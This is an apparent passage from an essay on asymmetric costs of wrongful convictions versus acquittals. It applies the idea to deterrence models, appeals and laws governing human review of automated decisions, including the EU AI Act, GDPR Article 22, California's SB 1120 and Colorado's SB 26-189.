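Criminal law has long treated its two errors unequally. In 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction at least ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, though he was stating a principle and probably didn't intend a formula.

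In the invented example of 1,000 defendants, if trials stay the same, letting defendants appeal frees about seven guilty people for each innocent person spared, which passes Blackstone's test. If the appeals cause trials to shift toward acquittal, the figure is 16, and the same right of appeal fails the test.

Most arguments for unequal weights are moral. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, offer an economic one that doesn't assume convicting the innocent is morally worse. They start from an earlier result by the economist Ivan Png, that both errors weaken deterrence equally. Let q be the chance of arrest, c the cost of punishment to the person punished, a the chance that a court convicts an innocent defendant and b the chance that it acquits a guilty one. A person who cares only about expected gains commits a crime if it brings in more than:

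q × c × (1 − a − b)

If q is 50%, c is $100,000, a is 5% and b is 10%, crimes worth less than $42,500 don't pay. Raising either error rate by five percentage points lowers that threshold to $40,000. Both errors weaken deterrence, because acquitting the guilty makes crime safer and convicting the innocent makes obeying the law less rewarding. If deterrence were all that mattered, courts should minimise a + b.

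But punishment is expensive. Prison costs the state money and the prisoner years of life. A wrongful conviction incurs those costs, and a wrongful acquittal avoids them. If C is the share of people who commit a crime, H the harm each crime does and s the full cost of punishing one person, the total cost to society for each member of the population is:

C × H + q × s × [C × (1 − b) + (1 − C) × a]

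Suppose courts start at the standard of evidence that minimises a + b and make it slightly stricter. The sum of the errors barely changes near its minimum, so the crime rate barely changes. But the courts punish fewer people, which saves money and suffering straight away. The best standard is therefore stricter than the one that minimises errors, and it allows more wrongful acquittals.

The model assumes that innocent and guilty people are equally likely to be arrested, which fits random checks better than ordinary detective work. It also assumes that people know the courts' error rates. Rizzolli and Saraceno find that the bias toward acquittal should shrink when the crime does great harm or the punishment costs little to impose, and suggest that this may explain why minor administrative penalties require less proof than criminal ones.

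By the same reasoning, the argument gives little support to lenient checks on AI agents, because refusing a command punishes nobody and loses only a few seconds. The reason to clear auto mode's blocks is that harmless commands are so numerous, not that blocking one is especially wrong. Closing someone's account is closer to a punishment, especially if they have years of work in it.

A strict standard of evidence also doesn't require one-way appeals. A country could demand strong proof before convicting anyone and still let both sides appeal when a court misapplied that standard. In *Double Jeopardy and False Acquittals*, Laudan (2006) argues that procedural rules should help courts reach correct verdicts and catch their mistakes. By that test, Laudan considers the one-way appeal probably "the single largest source of avoidable error" in the justice system, because it leaves known mistakes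 in place.

The strength of this objection depends on how much worse a wrongful conviction is than a wrongful acquittal. In the example, letting both sides appeal would leave about 91 mistaken verdicts, compared with 121 if only defendants could appeal, which fits Laudan's complaint. But about 15 of the 91 would be wrongful convictions, against five of the 121. Defendants-only appeals are therefore better if a wrongful conviction is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and Blackstone's ratio of ten is well above that. The example also assumes that prosecutors appeal every acquittal. If they appealed only the clearest mistakes, two-way appeals would put fewer innocent people at risk, and the threshold would rise.

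### Laws that fix the direction

When the party making decisions bears only one of the errors, lawmakers sometimes choose the direction for it. These four laws all protect the person whom the decision affects:

| Law | When a person must or may step in | Error the law leaves without a remedy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Before anyone acts on a biometric match | A match the system missed | Applies from December 2027 |
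| California's SB 1120 | Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary | Approval of unnecessary care | Took effect in January 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | When software alone makes a significant decision | A mistake in the person's favour, which nobody contests | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | After an adverse decision, on request | A mistake in the person's favour | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

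**Biometric identification.** The EU AI Act covers systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a station with a list of suspects. Under Article 14(5), as adopted in 2024, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either person can reject the match but neither can add one, so the rule creates two clear-only reviews in a row.

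Suppose a system scans 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. It correctly identifies nine and wrongly matches 100 others. Two reviewers then check each match independently, and it stands only if both confirm it. If each reviewer confirms 20% of the false matches and 90% of the true ones, four false matches and about seven true ones remain. Review therefore spares 96 innocent people and loses an average of 1.7 wanted ones, so the break-even ratio is about 56 innocent people spared for each wanted person lost. Police should accept that trade when looking for shoplifters, but might reject it when looking for a missing child's abductor.

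The rule has an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most damage in these uses. On June 29, 2026, the EU adopted the final text of amendments that delay the rule, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Duties for this class of high-risk system now begin on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

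California's SB 1120 bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional has to make that decision. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so software can still approve unnecessary treatment. Insurers pay for that mistake, so they have their own reasons to look for it. Leaving it uncorrected is therefore easier to defend than in biometric identification, where a missed match may harm a stranger. The law's weak point is that a clinician could sign hundreds of denials a day on the software's advice, which would satisfy the requirement that a professional decide but correct few wrong denials.

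Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The wording doesn't limit review to refusals, but mistaken approvals tend to go unchallenged because the person affected is the one who may ask, and someone who got a loan by mistake has no reason to complain. The word "solely" leaves another gap, because adding a person to the process can take a decision outside the article even if that person rarely disagrees with the software.

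In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the article should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. A compromise draft among member states early in 2026 appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed a negotiating position in October, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could not begin until the European Parliament settled its own, so the existing article still applied.

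**Adverse decisions in Colorado.** A 2024 Colorado law would have let people appeal adverse decisions by high-risk AI systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, lets a person ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" if an automated system materially influenced an adverse decision about them. It covers jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. An adverse decision can be a refusal or an offer on much worse terms.

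The organisation must explain the decision within 30 days, which helps people notice mistakes they would otherwise miss. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". This last requirement is meant to stop reviewers from copying the output, but the law doesn't require hiding it from them.

Colorado's law requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which lets the organisation weigh its own costs even though a wrong refusal harms the applicant. The law also excludes content moderation and fraud prevention, so it gives people no right of review when a platform removes their post or a fraud filter stops their payment. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out.

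In October 2026 the detailed rules were still in draft. The attorney general's office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber wanted at least a year to comply, arguing that a promise of restraint doesn't bind the office later.

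Under California's new privacy rules, which start on the same day, businesses must either let people opt out of automated decisions beforehand or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Unlike an appeal, an opt-out doesn't depend on someone first receiving a wrong decision and noticing it. But the rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, so they exclude many systems that only advise a person, which Colorado's rules cover.

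All these rights work best when correcting one person's decision leaves everyone else's unchanged, as with a loan. They are harder to apply to hiring. If software wrongly rejects the best applicant and the employer hires someone else, a successful review a month later can't restore the applicant's chance unless there is another vacancy or the employer dismisses the person it hired. Unless the employer holds the job open during the review, a right to challenge refusals can come too late to correct even the errors it is meant for.
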